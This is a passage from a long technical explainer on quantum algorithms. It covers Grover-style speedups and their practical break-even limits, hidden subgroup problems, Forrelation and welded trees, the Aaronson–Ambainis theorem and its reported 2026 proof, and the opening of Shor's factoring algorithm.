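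Amplitude amplification extends Grover's quadratic speedup to randomized methods. Brassard, Høyer and colleagues (2000), in *Quantum Amplitude Amplification and Estimation*, replaced Grover's equal superposition with the output of any quantum procedure that makes no measurements and succeeds with probability a. A randomized classical program can serve as the procedure once rewritten with reversible gates. Ordinary repetition takes about 1/a runs, because each run adds roughly a to the chance of success. Amplification instead increases the amplitude, which starts at √a and grows by about 2√a per round, so the number of rounds is proportional to 1/√a.

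The geometry is the same as before, but the starting angle θ now satisfies sin²θ = a, where a is the procedure's chance of success. Grover's algorithm is the case a = 1/N. Each round runs the procedure once backward and once forward. If the procedure succeeds once in a million tries, amplification needs about 785 rounds, or about 1,600 runs instead of a million. If a is unknown, the algorithm can pick the number of rounds at random from a range that grows after every failure, and the average number of rounds is still proportional to 1/√a. Applied to Schöning's method, amplification reduces 1.33ⁿ steps to about 1.15ⁿ.

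Many other searches use backtracking. A person solving a sudoku this way fills in one cell at a time and goes back as soon as some cell has no legal value left. The partial solutions form a branching tree, and abandoning one early avoids searching every partial solution that builds on it. Amplitude amplification does not fit a deterministic search like this, since there is no probability of success to raise. Running Grover's algorithm over the ends of the branches does not work in general either, because it would need a quick way to compute where, say, the millionth branch ends. For many trees, the only known way to find out is to explore them.

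Montanaro (2015), in *Quantum walk speedup of backtracking algorithms*, avoids both obstacles. His algorithm starts with all the amplitude at the root of the tree and repeatedly mixes it between each partial solution and its extensions, which is called a quantum walk. Each step uses only the test for partial solutions and the rule that picks the next variable, so the machine doesn't need to know the tree's structure in advance. The walk leaves a large part of the starting state unchanged if the tree contains a solution, but changes nearly all of it if there is none. A standard quantum procedure called phase estimation can detect the difference.

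For a tree of V partial solutions and n variables, detecting a solution this way takes about √(Vn) tests. To find the solution, the algorithm moves down from the root, checking at each fork which branch contains one. This multiplies the number of tests by a small power of n. The method works for any backtracking rule, so a better classical rule also gives a better quantum search.

It may still not beat the best classical programs. Brehm and Weggemans (2024), in *Assessing fault-tolerant quantum advantage for k-SAT with structure*, compared both quantum methods with CaDiCaL, a leading classical solver. They generated random formulas with an adjustable amount of structure, meant to resemble industrial problems, and fitted how the running time grew with the number of variables n. The table gives s for running times that grow as 2^(sn), for formulas with 11 variables in each condition. A lower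 s means slower growth.

| Method | Much structure | Little structure | No structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical solver | 0.080 | 0.507 | 0.563 |
| Quantum backtracking | 0.366 | 0.460 | 0.514 |
| Grover's algorithm | 0.509 | 0.513 | 0.509 |

On highly structured formulas, the classical solver performs far better than quantum backtracking. Besides backtracking, modern solvers work out which choices caused each dead end and add a condition that rules out repeating them. Quantum backtracking therefore speeds up an older and weaker kind of classical program. It scales better than the solver on formulas with little structure, but its overhead is so large that it would have to run for longer than the age of the universe before it overtook the solver, even if each layer of resource-intensive gates took only 10 nanoseconds.

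Grover's algorithm did better on formulas with no structure, overtaking the solver after about 7 hours. This assumes that each layer of gates takes a microsecond and that the quantum computer can run many resource-intensive gates at once. When Brehm and Weggemans assumed instead that these gates run one at a time, no quantum method beat the solver within a day on any of the formulas. In 2019, Earl Campbell, Ankur Khurana and Montanaro had estimated that a quantum computer would take about a day where a classical one would take 15 to 500 years. But they used only unstructured formulas and assumed the quantum computer could do much of its work in parallel, and their backtracking algorithm reported only whether a solution existed.

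### Why extra machines help less

A thousand classical machines can each search a thousandth of the candidates and finish a thousand times sooner than one machine. If k quantum machines running Grover's algorithm divide up N candidates, each needs about √(N/k) rounds, so the search finishes only √k times sooner, or about 32 times sooner with a thousand machines.

This happens because each round builds on the one before. A classical search that stops after a tenth of its time has a 10% chance of having found the answer. A Grover search that stops after a tenth of its rounds has turned the arrow only about 9° of the necessary 90°, so its chance of success is about 2.4%. Many short Grover searches are therefore much less productive than one long one.

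Zalka proved that no other arrangement avoids this penalty, even if the machines share entangled states. With k black boxes working at once, each time step has a total weight of k, instead of 1, to spread over the candidates. The limit of 4T² in the proof above becomes 4kT², so T must be at least about √(N/2k). *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm* found that a straightforward parallel version of partial search was no better than existing schemes. Better designs, including ones that AI systems find, can reduce the time by a constant factor but can't change the square-root scaling.

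The quantum advantage shrinks by a factor of √k when k quantum computers are compared with k classical ones. This matters because most problems that Grover's algorithm speeds up are easy to spread over many classical processors.

### Slow gates and break-even times

Quantum computers are also slower at each step. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* that an error-corrected Toffoli gate on superconducting hardware would take about 170 microseconds, mostly because the machine has to prepare a magic state for it. A classical chip performs a comparable operation in well under a nanosecond.

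Their break-even calculation is short. Suppose the quantum computer needs M queries of t_Q seconds each, and the classical computer needs M² queries of t_C seconds each, divided over S processor cores. The two finish together when M = S·t_Q/t_C, and the time this takes is

S × t_Q² / t_C

Babbush and colleagues estimate that a very simple test of 100 Toffoli gates takes 17 milliseconds on a quantum computer (t_Q) and 33 nanoseconds on a classical core (t_C). The quantum computer then breaks even with a single core after 2.4 hours. Against 3,000 cores, which the quantum computer might need just for its own error correction, breaking even takes about a year.

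They also worked through a real algorithm, simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a solution and gradually stops accepting those that make it worse. The table below gives the break-even times for a problem with 512 variables. The cubic and quartic rows are hypothetical, as nobody knows of such large speedups for this task.

| Speedup | Against 1 core | Against 1,000 cores | Against 1 million cores |
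|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) reaches the same conclusion under assumptions more favorable to the quantum computer. It compares one custom classical chip with a hypothetical quantum computer that has 10,000 logical qubits and gates that take 10 microseconds, and requires the quantum computer to match the chip's running time on a problem that takes at most about two weeks. With a quadratic speedup, each query could contain at most 68 simple logic operations, while testing one key of a modern cipher takes thousands. With a cubic speedup, the limit rises to 12.5 million.

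Hoefler and colleagues also ruled out using Grover's algorithm to search a database, the use that many popular accounts give for it. The quantum computer they assumed could read data at 1 gigabit a second, 10,000 times more slowly than the classical chip. The classical chip would finish searching the records before the quantum computer had loaded them.

Break-even comes much sooner than in these estimates when a classical computer cannot divide the work, because S then stays near 1. Such problems are hard to find, because search, optimization and random sampling, where quadratic speedups are most common, are all easy to divide.

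Gate times have also become less of a fixed obstacle. The break-even time depends on the square of t_Q, so gates 100 times faster would shorten it 10,000-fold. In 2020 Toffoli gates were about 100 times slower than Clifford gates, but preparing a magic state now takes about as many resources as a Clifford gate, according to *The Fast for the Curious* (2025). If all of that saving turned into speed, the 880 years in the table would become 32 days. Against a million cores, which Babbush and colleagues consider practical for simulated annealing, break-even would still take 88 years. *The Fast for the Curious* also proposes speeding up computation by running gates in parallel and by using codes that need more physical qubits but allow faster gates. Even so, it predicts that quantum computers will remain much slower per operation than classical ones.

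Specialists have not become more optimistic about quadratic speedups since. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) finds that classical hardware still computes Bitcoin's hashes faster and more cheaply than quantum hardware. Kammerlander and colleagues exclude quadratic speedups from their 2026 compendium, on the working assumption that a practical advantage will probably require a larger speedup.

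### A worked example

Consider two searches with a single solution each, one among 2⁸⁰ candidates (about 10²⁴) and one among 2¹²⁰ (about 10³⁶). To make the comparison easy to follow, assume that classical hardware tests 10¹⁸ candidates a second and that one quantum computer completes a round of Grover's algorithm every millisecond. The classical times are for testing every candidate, and the average classical search would take half as long.

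| | 2⁸⁰ candidates | 2¹²⁰ candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Classical hardware | 14 days | 4 × 10¹⁰ years |
| One quantum computer | 27 years | 3 × 10⁷ years |

Reaching the classical rate would require about 130,000 of the custom chips in Hoefler and colleagues' comparison if each test takes 10,000 logic operations. The quantum rate is generous, because a millisecond leaves time for only about six Toffoli gates in a row, at 170 microseconds each.

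At these rates, the quantum computer is slower on the smaller search. It is more than a thousand times faster on the larger one, but still takes 30 million years, which is too long to be useful. The two machines take the same time, some 20,000 years, at about 2⁹⁹ candidates, so the classical hardware is faster for every search that finishes within a human lifetime.

To finish in one year, the larger search would have to run about 29 million times faster. Because the speedup from adding quantum computers grows only with the square root of their number, this would take 29 million squared, or about 8 × 10¹⁴ machines, roughly 100,000 for every person alive. Classical hardware would need about 4 × 10¹⁰ copies of the original installation to finish the same search in a year.

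Faster rounds help much more than extra machines, because the number of machines needed falls with the square of the time per round:

| Time per round | One machine, 2⁸⁰ candidates | Machines needed to search 2¹²⁰ in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 27 years | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 microsecond | 10 days | 8 × 10⁸ |
| 1 nanosecond | 14 minutes | about 820 |

At a microsecond per round, a single quantum computer would be slightly faster than the whole classical installation on the smaller search. A superintelligence that designed better hardware might reach that speed if the test was simple enough. A nanosecond per round looks infeasible for any known design. Every round contains a complete run of the test, and in the usual designs each layer of Toffoli or T gates has to wait for a measurement and for classical electronics to process the result. Brehm and Weggemans note that a nanosecond is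 already close to one clock cycle of an ordinary laptop, so the electronics could not keep up.

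## The structure that superpolynomial speedups require

Grover's algorithm works on any search because it doesn't use the problem's structure, which is also why its speedup is only quadratic. Algorithms with much larger speedups depend on some regularity in the problem that interference can reveal. Daniel Simon found one of the earliest of these speedups in 1994, for a puzzle with no practical use, and Shor developed his factoring algorithm from that work.

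### Simon's problem

A black box computes a function f from n-bit strings to n-bit strings. It comes with a promise that f gives the same output on two different inputs exactly when they differ by a hidden string s, so that

f(x) = f(x ⊕ s)

Here x ⊕ s means x with its bits flipped wherever s has a 1. The task is to find s.

A classical program has to find two inputs with the same output. After q queries it has compared about q²/2 pairs, and each pair that fails to match rules out only one candidate for s. Since there are about 2ⁿ candidates, it needs about 2^(n/2) queries, or about a million billion when n = 100.

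The quantum algorithm repeats a short routine:

1. Apply Hadamard gates to n qubits in state 0, so that every x has the same amplitude, and query the box once.
2. Measure the output qubits. The result is one value of f, and only the two inputs that produce it keep any amplitude. The input qubits are now in the state (|x⟩ + |x ⊕ s⟩)/√2 for some random x.
3. Apply Hadamard gates to the input qubits and measure them, which gives a string y.

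Measuring the input qubits straight after step 2 would give a random string, and repeating the routine would not help, because x would be different each time. The Hadamard gates in step 3 remove x from the result. They send |x⟩ to every string y with the sign (−1)^(x·y), where x·y counts the positions in which both strings have a 1. The amplitude of y is therefore proportional to

(−1)^(x·y) + (−1)^((x⊕s)·y) = (−1)^(x·y) × (1 + (−1)^(s·y))

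The random x now affects only the overall sign, which does not change any probability. If s·y is odd, the two terms cancel and y never appears. Every measured y therefore satisfies a linear equation about s:

s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ is even

If n = 3 and s = 110, the possible results are 000, 001, 110 and 111, each with probability ¼. If two runs give 001 and 111, the first gives the equation s₃ = 0, and the second then gives s₁ = s₂. The only nonzero string that fits is 110. For n = 100, about 101 runs are enough on average.

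Very few functions satisfy the promise, about one in 1,400 for n = 3 and about one in 2.4 billion for n = 4.

Daniel Lidar's team at the University of Southern California and Johns Hopkins ran a variant of the problem on two of IBM's 127-qubit processors, according to SciTechDaily's *Quantum Computers Just Reached the Holy Grail* (2025). The team reported a gap between quantum and classical performance that grew exponentially with the size of the problem. The claim does not depend on an assumption about the best classical algorithm, because a theorem sets the minimum number of queries any classical algorithm needs. But the experimenters had to build the hidden string into the black box, so they already knew the answer.

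### Hidden subgroups

Simon's problem is a case of the hidden subgroup problem. A group is a set with an operation, such as addition, that combines any two elements and can always be undone. A subgroup is a smaller group inside it. For example, the multiples of 5 form a subgroup of the integers, and adding 1 to each of them gives a shifted copy: 1, 6, 11 and so on. The hidden subgroup problem is to find an unknown subgroup H, given a black-box function that has the same value throughout each shifted copy of H and different values on different copies.

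In Simon's problem, the group is the n-bit strings under ⊕, and H contains just 00…0 and s. In period finding, the quantum part of Shor's algorithm, the group is the integers under addition, and H consists of the multiples of the unknown period.

The same routine works in both cases. It queries the function once on a superposition of the whole group and measures the output, which leaves a superposition over one randomly shifted copy of H. A quantum Fourier transform then turns the shift into a factor that doesn't affect the probabilities, and the final measurement in each run gives a linear constraint on H. The Hadamard gates in Simon's algorithm are the Fourier transform for bit strings.

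How well this works depends on the group:

| Group | Related problem | Best known quantum algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Bit strings under ⊕ | Simon's problem | Polynomial time |
| Other finite groups in which order does not matter | Factoring, discrete logarithms | Polynomial time |
| Real numbers under addition | Pell's equation | Polynomial time |
| Rotations and reflections of a regular polygon | Some lattice problems | Faster than exponential, slower than polynomial |
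| Rearrangements of n objects | Whether two networks are the same apart from their labels | No efficient algorithm known |

Solving Pell's equation, x² − dy² = 1, means finding whole numbers x and y for a given d. For d = 61, the smallest solution apart from x = 1, y = 0 has x = 1,766,319,049. For larger d, the solution can have so many digits that no computer could write it down, so the practical task is to compute its logarithm, log(x + y√d). Sean Hallgren found a way to treat this logarithm as the period of a function, and a quantum computer can find that period in polynomial time. The best classical methods take superpolynomial time, according to Kammerlander and colleagues.

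The routine is harder to apply to groups in which the order of operations matters. For example, rotating a polygon and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it first. For such groups, the Fourier transform produces matrices instead of single numbers, and nobody knows in general which measurement would reveal H. Mark Ettinger, Peter Høyer and Emanuel Knill showed that a polynomial number of queries provides enough information to identify H in any finite group, but extracting that information may take exponential time. The polygon case matters for lattice-based encryption, which governments and companies are adopting as a defense against quantum computers.

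Researchers have proved that the straightforward Fourier method fails for rearrangements. Much of the interest in this case came from graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure. In 2015 László Babai announced a classical algorithm for that problem that is only slightly slower than polynomial, which leaves little room for a dramatic quantum speedup.

### Forrelation and welded trees

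Two other black-box speedups do not use a hidden subgroup. In Forrelation, which Aaronson devised and which Raz and Tal adapted for their oracle, there are two functions f and g that give +1 or −1 for every n-bit string. The question is how closely g matches the Fourier transform of f, as measured by

Φ = 2^(−3n/2) × the sum of f(x) (−1)^(x·y) g(y) over all x and y

By the promise, Φ is either at least 3/5 or within 1/100 of zero. A quantum computer starts with equal amplitudes, multiplies each by f, applies Hadamard gates, multiplies by g and applies Hadamard gates again. The amplitude of 00…0 is then Φ, so the probability of measuring 00…0 is very different in the two cases. A refined version of this algorithm needs only one query. A classical algorithm needs nearly 2^(n/2) queries, because every value of f contributes a tiny amount to every value of its Fourier transform, so a small sample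 reveals almost nothing about Φ.

Andrew Childs and colleagues described the welded-trees problem in 2003. It uses two binary trees, each branching n times from its root. Each end point of one tree connects to two randomly chosen end points of the other, so that the connections form a single loop. Every junction has a random name, and a query takes a junction's name and returns the names of its neighbors. The solver starts at one root, the entrance, and must find the other root, the exit.

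A program that walks at random soon reaches the middle, because two of the three paths at each junction lead there, but past the middle two of the three lead back. The program cannot distinguish the two directions, and Childs and colleagues proved that every classical method needs exponentially many queries to find the exit. A quantum walk spreads its amplitude evenly over all junctions at the same distance from the entrance. With n = 50, there are about 4.5 million billion junctions but only 102 distances, so the walk behaves as if it were on a line of 102 points. Its amplitude moves toward the exit as readily as back toward the middle, and it reaches the exit in polynomial time without producing a route.

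Neither speedup has yet led to a useful application, mainly because nobody knows of a useful problem that could supply the black box. A network with 4.5 quadrillion junctions is too large to store, so a practical version would need a short rule that generates the network, and that rule would usually reveal the exit. Forrelation needs two easily computed functions that a classical program can't easily tell are related, even though one correlates with the Fourier transform of the other. Nobody knows of a practical source of such pairs.

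In 2023, Ryan Babbush, Dominic Berry and others used welded trees to show that a quantum computer could simulate certain networks of masses and springs exponentially faster than a classical one. No one has yet found such a network whose motion would be useful to know.

### Functions with an answer for every input

Simon's problem, Forrelation and welded trees all come with a promise about the input. A total function has no such promise, so an algorithm for it must give the right answer on every possible input. One example is determining whether a string of N bits contains any 1s, which Grover's algorithm does with about √N queries.

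Robert Beals, Harry Buhrman and colleagues proved in 1998 that quantum computers can reduce the number of queries at most polynomially for total functions. If a quantum algorithm needs Q queries, a classical one needs at most about Q⁶. Scott Aaronson, Shalev Ben-David, Robin Kothari, Shravas Rao and Avishay Tal later showed that the right exponent is 4 (Microsoft 2020).

Their proof combines two measures of a function's complexity. The first is its degree, which is the degree of the polynomial that equals it on every string of 0s and 1s. The second is its block sensitivity, which is the largest number of separate groups of bits in any one input where flipping any single group changes the answer. A classical algorithm never needs more queries than the product of the two. Both are at most about Q². For block sensitivity this follows from the same argument that limits Grover's search, and for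 degree from a theorem Hao Huang proved in 2019. A classical algorithm therefore needs at most about Q⁴ queries.

Ambainis and colleagues had already found a total function with a gap of this size, so nobody can lower the exponent for classical algorithms that make no random choices. The largest known gap for randomized algorithms is cubic. The 2020 work also limits speedups for many questions about networks, such as whether every point is connected to every other. A quantum algorithm needs at least about n queries to answer such a question on a network of n points, while a classical one can check every possible link with about n²/2.

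These results do not cover problems where, say, half of all inputs satisfy the promise, and a quantum computer might conceivably have had an exponential advantage on those problems.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

In 2008 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that no such advantage exists because a classical algorithm can imitate any quantum algorithm on most inputs. If the quantum algorithm makes T queries, the classical one would estimate its probability of answering yes to within ε, on all but a fraction δ of inputs, using a number of queries polynomial in T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

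They reduced this claim to a statement about polynomials. A quantum query multiplies an amplitude by −1 when the bit xᵢ is 1, which is the same as multiplying it by 1 − 2xᵢ. After T queries, every amplitude is therefore a polynomial of degree at most T in the input bits, and every probability, being a sum of squares, has degree at most 2T. For the two-bit puzzle of Deutsch and Jozsa, the probability of answering "equal" is

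(1 − x₀ − x₁)² = 1 − x₀ − x₁ + 2x₀x₁

This has degree 2 after one query. (The two sides agree because x² = x when x is 0 or 1.) Such a polynomial stays between 0 and 1 even on inputs that break the promise, because its value is still the algorithm's probability of answering yes.

The conjecture concerns two properties of a polynomial p that stays between 0 and 1. Its variance measures how much it varies over random inputs. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in p when that bit flips. Turturean (2026), in *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*, proved that if p has degree at most d, some bit has

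influence ≥ c × variance^(5/2) / d⁶

where c is a constant of about 0.0025. The bound does not depend on the number of bits. The best earlier bounds for all such polynomials shrank exponentially with the degree.

Two examples show why the variance and the degree both have to appear. The average of n bits has degree 1 and each bit has an influence of 1/n², but the variance also shrinks, to 1/(4n). In a majority vote among n bits, the variance stays at ¼ while each influence falls to 1/√n or less, but the degree grows with n. A polynomial in which every bit is unimportant must either hardly vary or have a high degree, which requires many quantum queries.

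### How a classical program uses the theorem

The classical program can calculate p from the description of the quantum algorithm without making any queries. It then queries the most influential bit and substitutes its value into p, which leaves a polynomial in fewer bits. It repeats this until the polynomial hardly varies, then outputs the polynomial's average value.

The influences of all the bits add up to at most 2T at the start. Each lookup reduces the total, on average, by the influence of the bit that the program looked up. By the theorem, that influence is substantial as long as the polynomial still varies noticeably, so the program must soon stop on most inputs. Turturean's bound on the number of queries is

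(4T)⁸ / (ε¹⁴ δ⁸)

For ten quantum queries and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 7 × 10³⁴, which is too large to be of practical use. The formula shows only that the growth is polynomial.

*A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) considerably lowered the bound on classical queries for an equivalent version of the claim. Suppose a fraction δ of all inputs satisfies the promise, and the classical program may be wrong on a fraction ε of those. The program then needs at most about Q⁶/(εδ)² queries, where Q is the number of quantum queries. With Q = 10 and both fractions at 0.1, that is 10¹⁰ times a constant.

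### The main steps of the proof

In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026), Blanc, Docter and colleagues at Stanford and MIT rearranged the argument for other specialists. They accepted a weaker bound, variance⁸/d¹², to make the ideas clearer.

The proof starts from certificates. For a yes-or-no function, a certificate at an input is a set of bits that settles the answer whatever the other bits are. In a majority vote over n bits that are all 1, a certificate must contain more than half the bits. A fractional certificate gives each bit a weight, so that changing the answer requires flipping bits with a total weight of at least 1. In the same vote, a weight of 2/n on each bit is enough, for a total of only 2. For a polynomial p, the condition is that flipping any set of bits changes p by at most their total weight. Avantika Agarwal and Ben-David had proved that a polynomial of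 degree d that stays between 0 and 1 has such a certificate at every input, with a total weight of at most about d², and this is the only step that uses the degree.

Next, the proof turns the polynomial p into a yes-or-no function by choosing a threshold t and answering yes when p(x) is above t. Dividing the old certificate at x by the distance between p(x) and t gives a certificate for the new function. Inputs for which p(x) is close to t therefore have very heavy certificates.

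The central inequality is

largest influence ≥ 4 × A₁ × A₀

A₁ is an average over all inputs, where each yes-input counts as 1 divided by the weight of its certificate and each no-input counts as 0. A₀ is the same with yes and no exchanged. Because these are averages, a few very heavy certificates near the threshold have little effect. An older inequality gave a bound based on the heaviest certificate, but it is useless here because that certificate can be arbitrarily heavy.

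Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang had proposed a similar plan in 2023, using an inequality that involved certificates for only one of the two answers. A function called Tribes is a counterexample to that inequality. It divides the bits into groups and answers yes if some group is all 1s. One such group is enough to certify a yes, so those certificates are light, yet every bit has a tiny influence. The certificates for no are heavy because they need a 0 from every group, so Tribes does not refute an inequality that includes both kinds of certificate.

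The proof of the inequality compares a yes-input x with a no-input y. Ordinary certificates for x and y must share a bit on which the two inputs differ, since otherwise some input would match both certificates and have to be both a yes-input and a no-input. This shared bit makes the bound easy to prove for ordinary certificates. Fractional certificates can overlap far less. For the majority function on n bits, if x is all 1s and y is all 0s, the products of the two weights on each bit add up to only 4/n.

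The proof gets around this with a third input z, which is also a yes-input and lies close to y. For any given bit, the fraction of all pairs in which z differs from y is at most a quarter of that bit's influence. But y's certificate guarantees that every yes-input is at some distance from y, so the influences must be large enough to allow for that distance.

The last step is to show that a suitable z always exists. The proof reduces this to the case where y is the exact opposite of x, where the task is to find a rearrangement of the yes-inputs that sends each x to a point near its opposite. Flipping the bits of x one at a time, and skipping any flip that would change the answer to no, nearly works. However, z must also differ from x in a particular set of bits, and this rule can violate that requirement. Blanc and colleagues therefore use a matrix whose determinant is a sum, with plus and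 minus signs, over all rearrangements. Many terms cancel, and any rearrangement that survives can be adjusted to meet the requirement without ending up farther from the opposites. The argument shows that a suitable rearrangement exists but gives no direct way to build it, and Turturean lists finding a direct construction as an open problem.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem is about random inputs. It places no useful limit on Simon's problem, because the number of classical queries it allows grows as the promise becomes rarer. Forrelation is also consistent with the theorem. For randomly chosen f and g, Φ is nearly always close to zero, so a classical program can answer "unrelated" without querying either function and be right on almost all inputs.

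Girish, Mittal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that the conjecture is equivalent to versions for two other kinds of random input, one where each bit is 1 with some fixed probability other than ½ and one where a fixed share of the bits are 1s. Turturean's proof therefore settles those versions too.

Like other results in the query model, the theorem counts only queries. A classical program might need exponential time to find the most influential bit, so a quantum computer could still be much faster in practice.

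It does, however, make it harder to prove, as theorists had hoped to, that quantum computers beat classical ones on yes-or-no problems when both can query a random oracle. Blanc and colleagues explain that proving such an advantage on typical inputs would now also prove that quantum computers can efficiently solve some promise problems that classical computers cannot, even without an oracle. Whether they can has been an open question since the 1990s.

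Within these limits, the theorem covers every quantum algorithm, including any that a superintelligence might design. To get a superpolynomial reduction in queries on a yes-or-no problem, a superintelligence would have to find a problem whose inputs are guaranteed to meet some special condition.

### A search problem with random inputs

The theorem does not extend to problems that ask for a solution instead of a yes or no. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem that a quantum computer solves with polynomially many queries to a random oracle, while every classical algorithm needs exponentially many.

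Their problem uses an error-correcting code, a set of allowed strings of symbols, called codewords, that differ from one another in many places. The oracle assigns a random bit to each possible symbol in each position. The task is to find a codeword whose symbols were all assigned 1. Anyone can check a proposed answer by querying the oracle once per symbol.

It is easy to choose symbols to which the oracle assigns the bit 1, and easy to write down a codeword, but hard to find a codeword made only of such symbols. A classical program that has made a limited number of queries knows most of the symbols of only a few codewords. Any other codeword passes the test only if many random bits all turn out to be 1. The quantum algorithm prepares one superposition of the strings that pass the test and another of the codewords, then combines them through a Fourier transform. This combination is possible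 because a related code has an efficient method for correcting errors. The problem's structure is therefore in the code rather than in the oracle's answers.

The problem has many solutions, and the quantum algorithm returns a different one each time, so asking for the first bit of the solution does not turn the problem into a yes-or-no question with a single right answer. The theorem guarantees that a classical program can estimate how often that bit is 1. But the program cannot build a whole solution this way, because each further bit depends on the earlier ones, and any particular sequence of earlier bits soon becomes too rare for the estimate to be accurate enough.

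### How far experts have checked the proof

Some caution is reasonable because an earlier attempt to prove the conjecture, which Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted in 2019, had to be withdrawn. The company Physical Superintelligence announced the new proof on November 6, 2026. It came from an AI research system that Turturean developed there. On November 8, the Russian news report *Искусственный интеллект решил 18-летнюю проблему квантовых вычислений* (2026) said that independent academic review was still under way.

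Even so, there is strong evidence that the proof is correct. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, has accepted the proof of the bound on influence. This rules out a faulty step, provided that the formal statement matches the original conjecture, which is short enough for specialists to compare the two. The step from polynomials to quantum algorithms comes from Aaronson and Ambainis's published paper.

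Specialists have also worked through the argument. Blanc and colleagues had proved a special case that summer, for quantum algorithms with few rounds of queries. They posted their version of the full argument on November 10 but do not intend it for a journal. Huffstutler and colleagues posted theirs the same day. They had spent four months on a similar approach and lacked one result, a special case of Turturean's inequality, which they proved again in full. Aaronson wrote that he does not fully understand the proof but considers it correct, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

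### From known speedups to useful problems

If large speedups need special structure, it makes sense to list the structures that work and look for them in practice, as Kammerlander and colleagues did in their October 2026 compendium. To qualify, a problem must have good evidence of a more than quadratic speedup in running time over the best known classical algorithm. A classical computer, another quantum computer or an experiment must also be able to check the quality of an answer efficiently. Bernstein and Vazirani's problem, Simon's problem, Forrelation and welded trees do not qualify because they lack a usable black box.

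The compendium sorts problems into two stages. At Stage I, there is evidence that a quantum algorithm performs well, typically on the hardest inputs. At Stage II, researchers can also generate specific instances on which they expect a quantum computer to beat the best classical methods. The compendium is meant to encourage a third stage, which would match such instances to a real need. In chemistry, for example, Stage I is an algorithm for simulating molecules, Stage II is a set of molecules that classical methods cannot handle, and Stage III is a molecule in that set that chemists need to understand.

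| Family | Stage II | Stage I |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden subgroups | Factoring, discrete logarithms, Pell's equation, counting points on curves, exponential congruences, Gauss sums, elliptic-curve isogenies | |
| Patterns hidden in noise | Tensor principal component analysis, noisy systems of parity equations, communities in networks with multi-way links | |
| Optimization | Includes optimal polynomial intersection | Structured exact optimization |
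| Quantum simulation | How disturbances spread through a quantum system | Ground-state energy, density of states, equilibrium properties, responses over time, shadow Hamiltonian simulation |
| Linear algebra | | Linear systems, linear differential equations, classical oscillators |
| Topology | | The Jones polynomial, which helps to tell knots apart |

More than half of the Stage II entries are hidden subgroup problems, whose clearest use is breaking encryption. Ground-state energy, which is central to the hopes for quantum chemistry, appears only at Stage I. The stages apply only to the results in the compendium, and Kammerlander and colleagues note that more advanced work may exist elsewhere.

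Kammerlander and colleagues argue that companies and research groups usually search in the wrong direction, starting with an important problem and trying to devise a quantum algorithm for it. This seldom succeeds, because most real problems lack the necessary structure. They recommend starting with a task that has a known quantum advantage and then looking for real problems that fit it. Few people know both the algorithms and the fields where they might apply, so a superintelligence that knew both could be unusually good at this search.

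The history of factoring supports their advice but also shows the risk of judging an algorithm too early. Simon's problem would have failed the compendium's test in 1994, as it does now. But Shor saw that the same method could find periods, and that finding periods was enough to factor large numbers.

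## Shor's algorithm and the cost of breaking RSA and elliptic curves

Most secure connections on the internet begin with public-key cryptography, which uses a public key and a private key known only to its owner. In RSA, the public key contains a number N that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor N can work out the private key. Elliptic-curve systems rely on a different problem, the discrete logarithm. Shor's algorithm solves both problems by finding the period of a function.

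### From factoring to a period

To factor N, pick a smaller number a that shares no divisor with it, and list the remainders that a, a², a³ and so on leave on division by N. For N = 21 and a = 2, they are

2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The list repeats every six steps, so the period r is 6. Because 2⁶ leaves the remainder 1, 21 must divide 2⁶ − 1, which splits into two factors:

2⁶ − 1 = (2³ − 1)(2³ + 1) = 7 × 9

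Since 21 divides the product but neither factor, it must share a divisor greater than 1 with each. Euclid's method for finding common divisors, which is fast even for huge numbers, gives 7 for the first factor and 3 for the second.

Some choices of a fail. With a = 4 the period is 3, which is odd, so the product does not split this way. With a = 5 the period is 6, but 5³ + 1 = 126 is a multiple of 21, so it does not help factor 21. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) prove that a random a works at least half the time when N is the product of two different odd primes, so a few attempts are enough.

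An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find r. For a 2048-bit N, the period r can be about 600 digits long, so nobody could list the remainders until they repeat.

### Finding the period with a Fourier transform

The quantum computer needs one register of qubits for the exponent x and another for the remainder. For N = 21, nine qubits are enough for the exponent, and they allow x to run from 0 to 511.

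1. Apply Hadamard gates to the exponent qubits, so that every x has the same amplitude.
2. Compute the remainder of 2ˣ in the second register. The circuit does not multiply by 2 over and over. It multiplies by 2, 2², 2⁴, 2⁸ and so on, once for each exponent qubit that is 1, and a classical computer works out these multipliers in advance. This step accounts for nearly all of the algorithm's cost.
3. Measure the second register. If the result is 4, only the exponents 2, 8, 14, …, 506 keep any amplitude.
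4. Apply the quantum Fourier transform to the exponent register and measure it.

The list of surviving exponents starts at a different place in each run. The Fourier transform keeps this from affecting the result, as the last Hadamard gates do in Simon's algorithm. On a register with M values, it acts as

|x⟩ → (1/√M) × the sum of e^(2πixc/M) |c⟩ over all c

The factor e^(2πit) is an arrow of length 1 that has turned through t full circles. The amplitude of the result c is therefore proportional to

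e^(2πi·2c/512) × (1 + w + w² + … + w⁸⁴), where w = e^(2πi·6c/512)

The starting exponent, 2, appears only in the first factor, which doesn't affect the probability. In the sum, each arrow is turned 6c/512 of a circle from the one before. If that turn is close to a whole number of circles, the arrows point in nearly the same direction and add up. For other values of c, they spread around the circle and mostly cancel. The measurement therefore tends to give a number close to a multiple of 512/6 (about 85.3).

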